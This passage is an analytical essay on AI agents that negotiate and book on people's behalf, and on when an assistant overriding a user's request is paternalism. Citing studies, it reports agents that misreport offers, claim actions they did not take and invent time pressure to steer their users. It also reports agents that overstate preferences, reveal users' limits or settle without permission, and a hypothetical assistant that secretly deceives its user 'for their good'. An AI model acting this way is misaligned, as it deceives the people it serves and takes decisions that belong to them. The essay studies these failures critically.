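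We can check the learning by asking the delegate what it would book if the partner agreed to anything. If it doesn't say the seaside, it has misunderstood the person. To check the bargaining, we can look for an outcome that both sides would have preferred, or give another negotiator the same instructions and see whether it does better. Any remaining shortfall is what the person gave up to reach an agreement. They chose to compromise only if they left the delegate free to do so.

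Compromise and weak bargaining can be hard to tell apart. The partner prefers the seaside to staying at home, so a tougher delegate could have held out for the seaside and got it. Whether the lake house was a sensible concession depends on how hard the person wanted to push someone they live with.

### A marketplace of delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents did all the trading. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the real market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants brought in the goods and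 exchanged them.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare its models. Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, represented everyone in the real market and in one of the others. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The people, goods and instructions stayed the same, so the comparison mostly tests how well the models bargain rather than how well they learn a person's preferences.

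Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For 44 items that both models sold in the two mixed markets, Opus got $3.64 more on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it also found better trading partners.

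The participants didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. The markets gave people different goods as well as different prices, so someone might reasonably prefer the market where they paid more but got something they liked better.

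Price also reflects only part of what people asked for. One participant, who would be trading with his coworkers, wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". A delegate that gave up a few dollars might have represented him well. Another asked his delegate to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

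One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. It had learned his taste remarkably well, but not that he had no need for a second one. A quick question to him would have prevented this mistake, which better bargaining couldn't fix. Anthropic says the experiment's lack of human involvement doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

Almost half of the participants said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers who worked for the company that made the delegates. The finding that better models get better deals may also depend on comparing two models from the same company. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated buyer-seller negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models created more value in total, but they didn't always get more of it for their own side. Alibaba's flagship kept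 only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' flagships.

The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6 percent for the stronger models. This is clearly poor bargaining, because the losing side would have done better with no deal. How the two sides divided the gains depended most on how patient the prompts told them to be. A user can set that patience to any level, however much delay would actually hurt them, so instructions mattered much more here than aggressiveness did in Project Deal.

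### Who writes the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that buy and sell, then compared the agents' deals with deals people negotiated themselves in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as people's, even though delegation might be expected to make results more uniform. When the researchers paired the same agents with different counterparties, the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions, which mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more.

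The economists call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". According to the part of their abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people's characteristics predict this ability, and it could become a new source of economic inequality. Giving everyone the same model would therefore not give everyone equally good representation, because someone who knows exactly what they want but explains it badly could still get a poor deal.

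Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with this one. The interviews may partly explain the difference, because Claude asked every participant about prices and preferences, so nobody had to think of everything a delegate would need to know. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's written instructions left out much of what their choices revealed, which suggests why interviews could help. Anthropic also tested only whether aggressive instructions helped, while Imas and his coauthors considered all the differences between people's instructions. Clearer instructions could therefore help a lot even if aggressive ones make little difference.

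### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A delegate can also stop users from interfering with its work. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a group, using a trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players trade coloured chips and earn more money the more their chips are worth. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first gains 30 cents by trading it for the second's green chip, and the second gains 40.

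The researchers assign these values, which removes the errors an AI might make in learning them. They then compare each group's total gain with the largest total possible without leaving anyone worse off. Some shortfall is normal. Qian and colleagues point out that no procedure can guarantee both an efficient result and honest behaviour when people bargain directly and keep their values private.

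Zhu and colleagues report results for 243 people who each played three games in groups of three. Each game offered a different kind of help. An adviser suggested moves that the player could accept or change, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves for the player, who could not veto them. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could also act without AI on any turn.

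| Help available | Group gain compared with human-only groups (share of the maximum) | Proposals made with AI | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 49% | 19% |

Human-only groups had reached about 54 percent of the maximum. The delegate's advantage over them is less certain than the paper's abstract implies. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The human-only groups also came from an earlier experiment. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to use the adviser or coach, while the delegate acted for them.

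Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who consulted the adviser about a proposal changed its suggestion 29 percent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only about 30 percent of players changed their offers after the coach commented on them. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original answer 96 percent of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

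The figures on completed trades only partly support this explanation. Trades proposed with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, close to the delegate's 3.29, and there were almost as many of them (158 compared with 160). The larger difference was in trades players proposed without help, which averaged 3.11 in delegate games but only 2.68 in adviser games. That difference accounts for about 85 percent of the gap in average gain per trade. What users did to the AI's suggestions therefore seems to have mattered less than how they played without it.

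Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers improved trading for the whole group. But they acknowledge that skilled players may have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate, which would also make the unaided trades look better.

### Was the human filter a mistake?

The users who ignored good suggestions may simply have misjudged them. They could earn more by trading better, and they played under pseudonyms, so they had little reputation to protect. The instructions also deliberately didn't tell them how good the AI was. Anyone who rejected its advice because they thought they could play better made a factual error.

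But the payoff measure counts only the value of chips, and some players may have cared about other things. Qian and colleagues found that people tended to offer trades that seemed fair. The group's score doesn't reflect a player's preference for an even swap over a more profitable trade. Others wanted to make their own decisions, including one player who loved the adviser because "I still have full control."

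Players who preferred to decide for themselves also gave up less than a dollar, because bonuses averaged $4.50 and access to a delegate raised individual gains by an estimated sixth. Even that increase could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues describe cautious, even offers as "relational labor" that builds trust, but they also say the simplest explanation for the results is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better. To separate these explanations, researchers could show players how much everyone had lost because of their changes and let them play again. Players who still chose smaller, more even trades would be showing that they prefer them. Those who now accepted the suggestions they had changed before had probably underestimated the AI.

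The experiment gives some evidence that delegates help groups earn more, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the delegates' trades if they understood the alternatives.

### Keeping the user involved

A delegate that consults its user could avoid some of these problems, such as the duplicate snowboard. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's bargaining changes when its user takes part, using 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some, the agent received a written description of the user's preferences and worked alone. In others, a language model played the user, who gave guidance at the start, answered questions during the bargaining and had to approve the final deal. The user could not see the messages between the agents.

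Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. Most of this gain came from simple contests over money, such as haggling over a price. Earnings did not clearly improve in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. A lower price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense, so the result doesn't contradict *Choose Your Agent*, which measured the gains of a whole group.

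The user's input also seems to have mattered more than their presence. When the user answered every question with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user conversed normally at the start and then switched to these passive replies, about half of the gain returned.

However, agents with a user also misrepresented that user more often. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4 percent of negotiations, compared with 2.9 percent without a user. One user described their goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. This misrepresents what the person asked for, even if it helps in bargaining, and it did little to increase payouts.

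Some agents also misled their own users. In 14.3 percent of negotiations with a user, agents misreported offers, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented time pressure. One agent persuaded its user to accept a deal by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to lower the price. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The average was still 8.6 percent when the user was passive.

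The experiment used simulated users, and real people might notice more of these falsehoods or provoke different ones. But the experiment shows a weakness in asking users to approve deals. If a delegate invents the seller's final offer, the user's approval isn't evidence that they wanted the compromise.

### Limits, permission and secrets

Whether a delegate may compromise depends on the authority it was given. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests delegates on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which contains 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each delegate has a mandate with two thresholds. It may accept an offer that meets the higher threshold by itself, must ask the person about an offer between the two, and must never accept one below the lower threshold. It also has private information to protect and some documents that it may share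 only with permission.

Liu's main measure, faithful success, requires the agent to reach the right outcome without breaking the person's limit, acting without permission or revealing secrets. Sometimes the right outcome is no deal, because no available deal fits the mandate. In 30 percent of situations, the simulated person tightens the limit partway through.

A simple program written for the task succeeded 92 percent of the time, so the task can be done well. The 17 language models that Liu tested had success rates between 6 and 75 percent. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48 percent broke at least one of the three duties. After the person tightened the limit, 13 percent of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

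Most models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165 but added that it would settle for $145 or more, and got exactly $145. That deal was within the mandate, so the person might never realise that the delegate had revealed their limit. When Liu added a sentence to the simple program's messages that revealed the limit, the program's average share of the available gains fell from 70 percent to zero.

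That is a worst case, because Liu's counterparty always exploits the limit after learning it, and current AI negotiators often don't. The tests also covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most ran without extended reasoning. The failure rates may therefore not apply to the leading commercial systems. Still, Liu's checks can distinguish compromises the delegate was allowed to make from those it wasn't, which can't be determined from the price or the number of deals.

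People can get worse deals even if their delegates make none of these mistakes. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied how people treat players they believe to be AI. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. Screens identified each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were human.

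In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round than players without it (£0.725 compared with £0.879). Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the agreements they joined. The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160) or as a delegate for a human (£0.148), though the researchers couldn't rule out a modest difference.

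No AI bargained in this experiment, so a skilled delegate might make up for the loss. In *Choose Your Agent*, players couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, and this may have protected the delegates from such a penalty. Neither experiment shows how well a skilled delegate would do if everyone knew it was an AI.

### Joint gains and individual requests

These experiments don't clearly show that higher joint gains meant giving individuals less of what they had asked for. In the delegate games in *Choose Your Agent*, players who never used AI for their proposals earned slightly more than players in human-only groups. The difference could be due to chance, but there's no sign that the delegates exploited these players. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model usually got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Agents could have reached agreements without the clearest failures,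 such as revealing a secret or settling without permission.

Joint gains can still conflict with individual requests. Choosing the lake house over the seaside raises the couple's combined score from 12 to 13, but the person breaks a promise. The chip players had nothing to protect but the value of their chips, and the sellers in Project Deal were mostly selling things they no longer wanted. None of these experiments tested whether a delegate would recognise a commitment that its user refused to trade for any gain.

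They also didn't model anyone's parts separately. The employee who wanted to sell his things without seeming like a haggler had two aims that could conflict, and his delegate had to balance them without asking him. Nash bargaining between delegates can't correct a mistake in that balance, because it starts from the delegates' scores. In the holiday example, the person could tell their delegate to treat the promise as one of the matters that require permission. The delegate could still find out whether the partner would accept the lake house, but it would have to ask before giving up the seaside.

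## When departing from a request is paternalism

If someone asks for a seaside holiday and an assistant books a lake house without checking, the assistant has made the decision for them, even if they would have agreed. A delegate that had to ask before giving up the seaside would have left the decision with the person it represents. Whether the assistant's choice is paternalistic depends on what it did and why, not on how good the holiday turns out to be.

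The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. (He is not Ronald Dworkin, who doubted that imaginary agreements bind anyone.) One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other person has not consented to it, and
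3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

The assistant in the holiday story meets all three. It deceived the user, did so without the user's consent, and acted only for what it took to be the user's good. Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases of interference. He distinguishes lies about means, which make a person's goals harder to reach but leave them able to reflect on those goals, from lies about what is worth valuing, which interfere with the reflection itself. The horrible hotel does both kinds of damage. It spoils the holiday, and the quarrel it causes gives the user false evidence about the relationship, so even a sincere decision to leave would rest on something the assistant staged.

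The lake house is harder to classify, because the answer changes with how the assistant goes about it.

| What the assistant does | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|
| Mentions the lake house, then books whatever the person chooses | No, because it interferes with nothing |
| Books the lake house unasked because it suits the person better | Yes, though only mildly if they can cancel |
| Books it after the person said "switch if you find somewhere better" | No, because the person consented |
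| Hides the seaside listings so that the person will pick the lake | Yes, because it withholds information they asked for |
| Books it because the owner pays a commission | No, because the motive is profit, but it is wrong for other reasons |

Acting without consent includes more than acting against someone's wishes. A person who never learns that the assistant switched hotels hasn't refused the switch, but they haven't agreed to it either, so the lack of a complaint doesn't justify it.

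Interference is the hardest condition to apply. Dworkin asks whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a potentially suicidal husband limits his liberty at all, since they are her pills. Similarly, an assistant that leaves the solo retreat off a list of suggestions takes away nothing the person had, but the person may have relied on the list being complete.

The condition about motives is also hard to apply, because companies build assistants for several reasons at once. A company might design an assistant to discourage late-night work partly for the user's sake and partly to protect its own reputation. If paternalism required concern for the user to be the only motive, hardly any commercial product would count as paternalistic. A more useful test is whether the company would cite that concern to justify the design.

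### A damaged bridge and an open window

John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even to end his life, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

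Dworkin defines the soft view as a limit on what the state may do, but it can easily be applied to assistants. A soft paternalist would let an assistant delay the seaside booking for an hour to mention the lake house. If the person still wants the seaside after seeing the lake house, the assistant must book the seaside, and only hard paternalism could justify overruling them.

Paternalistic interference also differs in whether it corrects someone's means or their ends. Suppose a man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. A weak paternalist would restrain him because he is wrong about the facts. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, any mistake is about values, and only a strong paternalist would interfere.

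The wording of the request doesn't show why the person chose the seaside. If they only wanted a restful, affordable week with their partner, the lake house serves that purpose better. But if they love the sea, or promised to visit a friend who lives there, being at the seaside is part of what they want.

The distinction between means and ends protects users less when the assistant has an elaborate theory of them. The assistant in the holiday story could claim that it corrected only a means, because on its theory the relationship was just a way to avoid loneliness. Whoever describes the ends therefore also decides what counts as correcting a means. Christiano's limit on corrections helps here too, because it lets the person describe their own ends.

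### Serving the person's own parts

Defenders of recombination can reply that an assistant serving Quiet, Thrift and Company imposes nothing foreign, because all three belong to the person. The reply has some force. Ben-Moshe examines it with two medical cases in *Internal and External Paternalism*.

In one case, a doctor gives blood products to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused them on religious grounds, because society thinks the patient's beliefs are mistaken. In the other, a riding accident leaves Mr R. paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later, with his mental capacity intact, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier, he had told his wife he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the trauma has distorted his judgment and that the hospital should not grant the request yet.

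Both interventions are paternalistic, but the doctor applies society's values while the intern applies Mr R.'s own. Ben-Moshe calls the intern's reasoning internal paternalism and thinks it is easier to justify. His further test is whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. A standard they would accept only after a blow to the head or some other non-rational conversion is effectively someone else's.

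Recombination passes the first test only partly, because the components come from the person but the rule for combining them often doesn't. Equal weights select the solo retreat, halving Thrift's scale selects the lake, and Quiet, Thrift and Company give no basis for choosing between these weightings. Ben-Moshe compares his view to a suggestion by the philosopher Davis that when someone's preferences conflict, we must respect any third preference they have about how to resolve the conflict. A person might want their family to come first, or might want to make such decisions themselves. If they want to decide for themselves, an assistant that runs a Nash bargain for them overrides that preference to serve the others.

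Pareto improvements avoid this problem because they need no weights. The lake house also passes the second test, since the person would see within seconds that it was better. But then the assistant can just ask, as with Fred and box B. Similarly, Ben-Moshe points out that if Mr R could immediately think his way back to his long-held values, the hospital would not need to act paternalistically. Interference can be justified only while someone can't yet deliberate properly, and it must not damage their ability to do so later. This second condition allows keeping the ventilator connected but rules out staging a quarrel.

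Ben-Moshe also limits how long the interference can last. If Mr R. talks his situation over for an extended period and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. Until then, they should have to keep explaining their reasoning to others who can hold them to account. An assistant needs a similar limit, because otherwise it could treat every refusal as a sign that the user hasn't thought long enough.

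The evidence for internal paternalism is also less reliable than it looks. The intern relies on something Mr R. said before the accident. A chatbot with two years of notes has far more evidence of this kind, but all of it describes the user as they were in the past. Agents already struggle to drop outdated notes after a user changes their mind, and an agent that regarded its notes as a record of the user's true self would have a seemingly principled reason to keep them.

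### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the best-known case for a mild form of paternalism, want to make "choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Their method is the nudge, which changes how people see their options without forbidding any or making them much more expensive. A school cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol everyone in a pension unless they opt out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that many nudges, such as warning labels, are not paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty.

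The phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't settle who decides, because Ben-Moshe notes that it can mean two things. A helper might accept someone's current ends and assist with the means, or might question those ends by appealing to a truer or better version of the person. The phrase is even less definite for a person with several parts. The city break is better than the lake house as judged by Thrift, but worse as judged by Quiet and Company.

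Economists who use this standard usually look for the preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly, and treat the rest of their behaviour as error. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and object that it depicts a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell causes the mistakes, and the economist has to work out what the agent inside wanted.

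The cafeteria example shows why this is a problem. Suppose a student takes whichever is at eye level, cake or fruit. Height is no reason to prefer either, so at least one of the choices looks like a mistake. But good reasoning would only lead the student to ignore the shelf height, without settling whether to want cake or fruit. Anyone who says that the student "really" prefers fruit is assuming that the student has a settled preference, and the student's behaviour gives no evidence of one.

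The objection to assuming an inner agent also applies to recombination, even though recombination starts from several conflicting preferences and never claims that there is a single true one. In the standard models, each part has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, which is what the inner agent was supposed to have. Dividing the student into Appetite and Health therefore creates two inner agents and requires a rule for resolving conflicts between their rankings. A recombiner who says only that every part ranks the lake house above the seaside assumes much less than one who says the person truly wants the solo retreat, so the objection matters most for procedures that use weights.

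Defenders of purification usually answer that it doesn't depend on an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this answer by separating procedural rationality, which is roughly about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether their attitudes fit together. If purification means only adjusting a person's preferences until they fit together, it doesn't have to assume a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but knowing that someone's preferences are inconsistent usually isn't enough to work out how they should change. The student, for example, could become consistent by always taking the fruit or by always taking the cake.

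### Departing only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare without guessing at hidden preferences. They say someone *unambiguously* chooses x over y if, roughly, they never choose y when x is available. Their rule counts x as better for that person only in this case. Under weak assumptions, these judgments never form a cycle. They also show that no other rule can make more comparisons without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

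According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the rule's main attraction is that it needs no assumptions about underlying objectives that might be impossible to verify. This is desirable because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't reveal those objectives.

If a person books cheap hotels in the morning and expensive ones late at night, neither kind is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the rule gives an assistant no grounds to cancel the expensive room. If the person turns down a damp hostel at every hour, the assistant can safely rank the hostel below both. A contrary choice in any one circumstance can block a recommendation, much as any member of Wentworth's pizza committee can veto a change, so the assistant can recommend fewer changes as it observes more circumstances.

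Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves some comparisons open, and they say it can be refined in principled ways. For example, we might ignore choices made under a false belief. That seems reasonable for Fred, who asked for box A only because he thought the diamond was in it. But if we also ignore the late-night bookings because the person was tired, we are again deciding which version of them counts.

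The holiday example shows a different limitation. Suppose we could see every choice the person would make by their usual majority vote. They would never choose the seaside when the lake house is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule supports moving them to the lake house. They would also never choose the lake house when the solo retreat is available, so the rule supports the retreat even more. An assistant that follows this rule is very unlikely to be paternalistic, but it can't help a part of the person that is always outvoted, such as Company here.

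A real assistant has usually never seen the person choose between the seaside and the lake house. The easiest way to find out which they would choose is to show the person both.

### When interference might be justified

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, ask when an AI system truly assists someone. In their model, which resembles the model of parts, they score each way of living separately on every goal that matters to the person and deliberately don't add the scores. A way of living is *maximal* if no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An AI may change which ways of living are available to someone only if, for each maximal one the person had before, they still have one that is at least as good on every goal. London and Heidari treat this condition as necessary but not always sufficient.

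We can apply the test to the holidays with Quiet, Thrift and Company as the goals. Every holiday is maximal except the seaside, which the lake house beats on all three. An assistant would pass the test if it removed the seaside from the list, but would fail if it made a final, non-refundable booking at the lake house without consent, because the person could no longer choose the city break's 9 for Thrift or the retreat's 10 for Quiet. So a change that is better for every part of a person can still wrong them if it closes off choices that were theirs to make. Removing the seaside also becomes impermissible once the model includes the promise to the friend, because no other holiday keeps that promise.

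The model counts only a person's informed, considered values. When someone makes an important choice because of a passing desire that conflicts with those values, London and Heidari call it a breakdown in agency. Infante and his coauthors would ask how anyone identifies the considered values. An assistant that got them wrong could mistake a good decision for a breakdown.

London and Heidari then describe when paternalism is justified, adapting an example from Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown one. The other pulls him off by the hand. This is justified, they say, because four things are true:

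- The friend knows what he would choose if he were informed and thinking carefully.
- He is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The burden of being pulled off the train doesn't outweigh the risk of letting him stay on it.

Stopping the whole train, or injuring him, would have been out of proportion.

A booking assistant can nearly always send a message, so it will rarely meet the requirement that there be no time to explain. But suppose the person is on a long flight and someone else is about to take the last room at the lake. The assistant could reserve that room with free cancellation, keep the seaside booking, and ask the person when the plane lands. This would interfere with very little, and only until the person could decide.

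London and Heidari stress that they are not recommending paternalistic design. They expect helpers to misjudge other people's values often. In one of their examples, someone installs a monitoring system for an older relative out of concern for her safety, when she cares more about her privacy. They also distinguish paternalism from exploitation, in which someone influences a person's choices for their own or a third party's material gain. The assistant that books the lake house for the commission is an example of exploitation.

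### What people and companies ask for

There is little evidence about how much paternalism people would accept from an assistant. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and every other value was mentioned by fewer than a quarter of people. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

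Some people asked for safety restrictions, while others rejected them. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction matters because unrequested advice about someone's relationship can be intrusive, even if they would welcome the same advice when they ask for it.

We can't tell from the study how many people object to being steered. Its category for influence also covers complaints about biased answers, and nobody asked participants about an assistant that overrides requests. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Two people who independently sorted the answers into categories reached only moderate agreement.

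Asking people directly whether they mind being steered might not give a reliable answer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Fox and Tannenbaum presented nudges as serving either liberal or conservative aims. People on the left mostly supported the nudges presented as liberal and opposed those presented as conservative, and people on the right did the reverse. Someone who says they don't mind being steered may only be approving of the aim.

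Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version), the model should avoid reading requests too literally or too freely and should consider the goals behind them. Claude should respect people's right to decide matters that are theirs to decide, and also care about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. It may decline a task, but it should do so openly rather than quietly deliver something else.

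The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also tell models to look beyond the wording of an instruction to its likely intention, without overstepping. A model must not pursue its own agenda by steering users. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly mention the conflict and leave the final decision to the user.

Both companies would apparently want an assistant to mention the lake house and then book the seaside if the person still preferred it. They differ more when a user has never mentioned a relevant goal. Anthropic treats well-being as a separate consideration, so Claude might comment on a user's weekend work even if they never said they wanted to rest. OpenAI's instruction about conflicting goals starts from what the user is trying to achieve. Neither document gives a method for settling conflicts among a user's own motives. Such documents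 also don't guarantee how models behave. Cahyono found that models from both companies silently left out safety warnings for users who liked short answers.

### Asking first

Even when an AI asks a person what they want, it can favour one part of them over another by picking the questions, as Kulveit warned in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. Asking may therefore not remove the problem, even though a person who chooses the lake house has not been overruled.

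If an assistant asks "Would you like to see somewhere cheaper?", it appeals to Thrift, the preference that most favors the city break among the holidays with the partner. If it asks "Would you like somewhere quieter, with more time together?", it appeals to Quiet and Company, and the person will probably choose the lake house. Both questions are honest and leave the decision to the person.

Kulveit's post gives three more reasons for caution. An AI that learns from people's reactions doesn't need to ask questions to gain this power, because its actions can provoke a reaction from one part of a person's mind. Inner conflict can also keep people from expressing approval or disapproval, so someone who stays silent after a proposal may be torn rather than in agreement. Questions in words mostly reach the conscious, explaining part of the mind. Kulveit suspects that this part pays close attention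 to social rules, in which case an assistant that relies on it might learn what the person thinks they ought to want.

A fairer question would describe the seaside, the city, the retreat and the lake in the same terms, say what the person would give up by choosing each, and make it easy to keep the original request. The assistant would still choose which features to describe, but the person could see which ones it chose and ask about others. The assistant should also ask an open question, such as whether anything else matters about this trip. The person might then mention the promise to the friend, which a comparison of price and noise would not bring up.

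How often to ask is harder to decide, because people who have to confirm every request start approving things without reading them. Asking makes most sense when the options differ a lot, when the choice would be hard to undo, or when the assistant's case for departing from the request depends on a motive the person never mentioned.

### Explaining and accepting a refusal

An explanation lets the person find the assistant's mistakes. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chat histories. For example, a model might infer from a request for help with a sick note that someone feels under pressure at work. The users were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or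 because it was accurate but they didn't want the system to know or use it.

Some participants wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences. Others didn't mind accurate inferences but wanted to limit who could use them, and were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the company that ran the chatbot. This suggests that people could find it useful to review a list of what has been inferred about them. But the study was small, and it tested how people felt about seeing inferences, not how they would feel about an assistant that acted on those inferences against a request.

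Telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a default option remained just as effective after people learned it had been chosen for its effect. An assistant that says "I've put the lake house first because I think you'd prefer it" has been honest, but the person may still pick the lake house because it came first.

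Consent can also be poor evidence when getting it helps a system meet its objective. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out that most people don't read the contracts they accept online. A system trained to maximise ad clicks, for example, can learn to present choices in a way that gets uninformed consent, even if no designer intended it.

They suggest borrowing from the law on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who owe loyalty and care to the people who rely on them. Fiduciary duties exist partly because nobody can specify in advance everything an expert should do, and they let a court review the expert's conduct afterwards. Proposed duties for AI assistants include avoiding conflicts of interest, making their objectives transparent and asking users for enough input. A trustee with several beneficiaries must also be impartial.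 They need not treat all the beneficiaries equally, but mustn't let self-interest or favouritism affect the balance. Applied to the parts of one person, this duty would forbid an assistant to give Thrift less weight because the assistant's maker earns more from expensive hotels, but it wouldn't determine how much weight Thrift should have.

The right to refuse means little if the assistant can keep arguing. Once the person has heard about the lake house and chosen the seaside, the assistant should book it and bring up the lake house again only if something changes.

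### Consent in advance

People can also ask an assistant in advance to stop them from doing something. London and Heidari describe someone who knows they are vulnerable to phone scams and, in a calm moment, sets up an AI system to disconnect scam calls, delete scam texts, or block purchases of gift cards after a suspicious message. Another example is software that stops people from sending messages when they are drunk by making them solve simple maths problems first. London and Heidari think such systems are permissible because the user starts them, foresees the behaviour they will prevent, and limits how much they restrict and for how long.

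*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a general principle. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they recognise that this could become paternalism if a system hides its values, pushes everyone towards a narrow set of them, and calls the pressure benevolent. They propose that users and communities decide what a system aims for. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may choose one that helps them act in line with their long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

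The principle is sound, but it leaves open who writes the list of available aims and which one applies to people who never choose. Most users will probably keep the default, just as most employees stay in the pension scheme their employer enrolled them in. Consent to something as vague as "help me flourish" also covers very little, and it wouldn't have entitled the holiday assistant to break up a relationship. People also have the same inner conflicts when they give consent as when they make requests, so if Thrift happens to be strong on the day they set up the assistant, it could shape their holidays for years.

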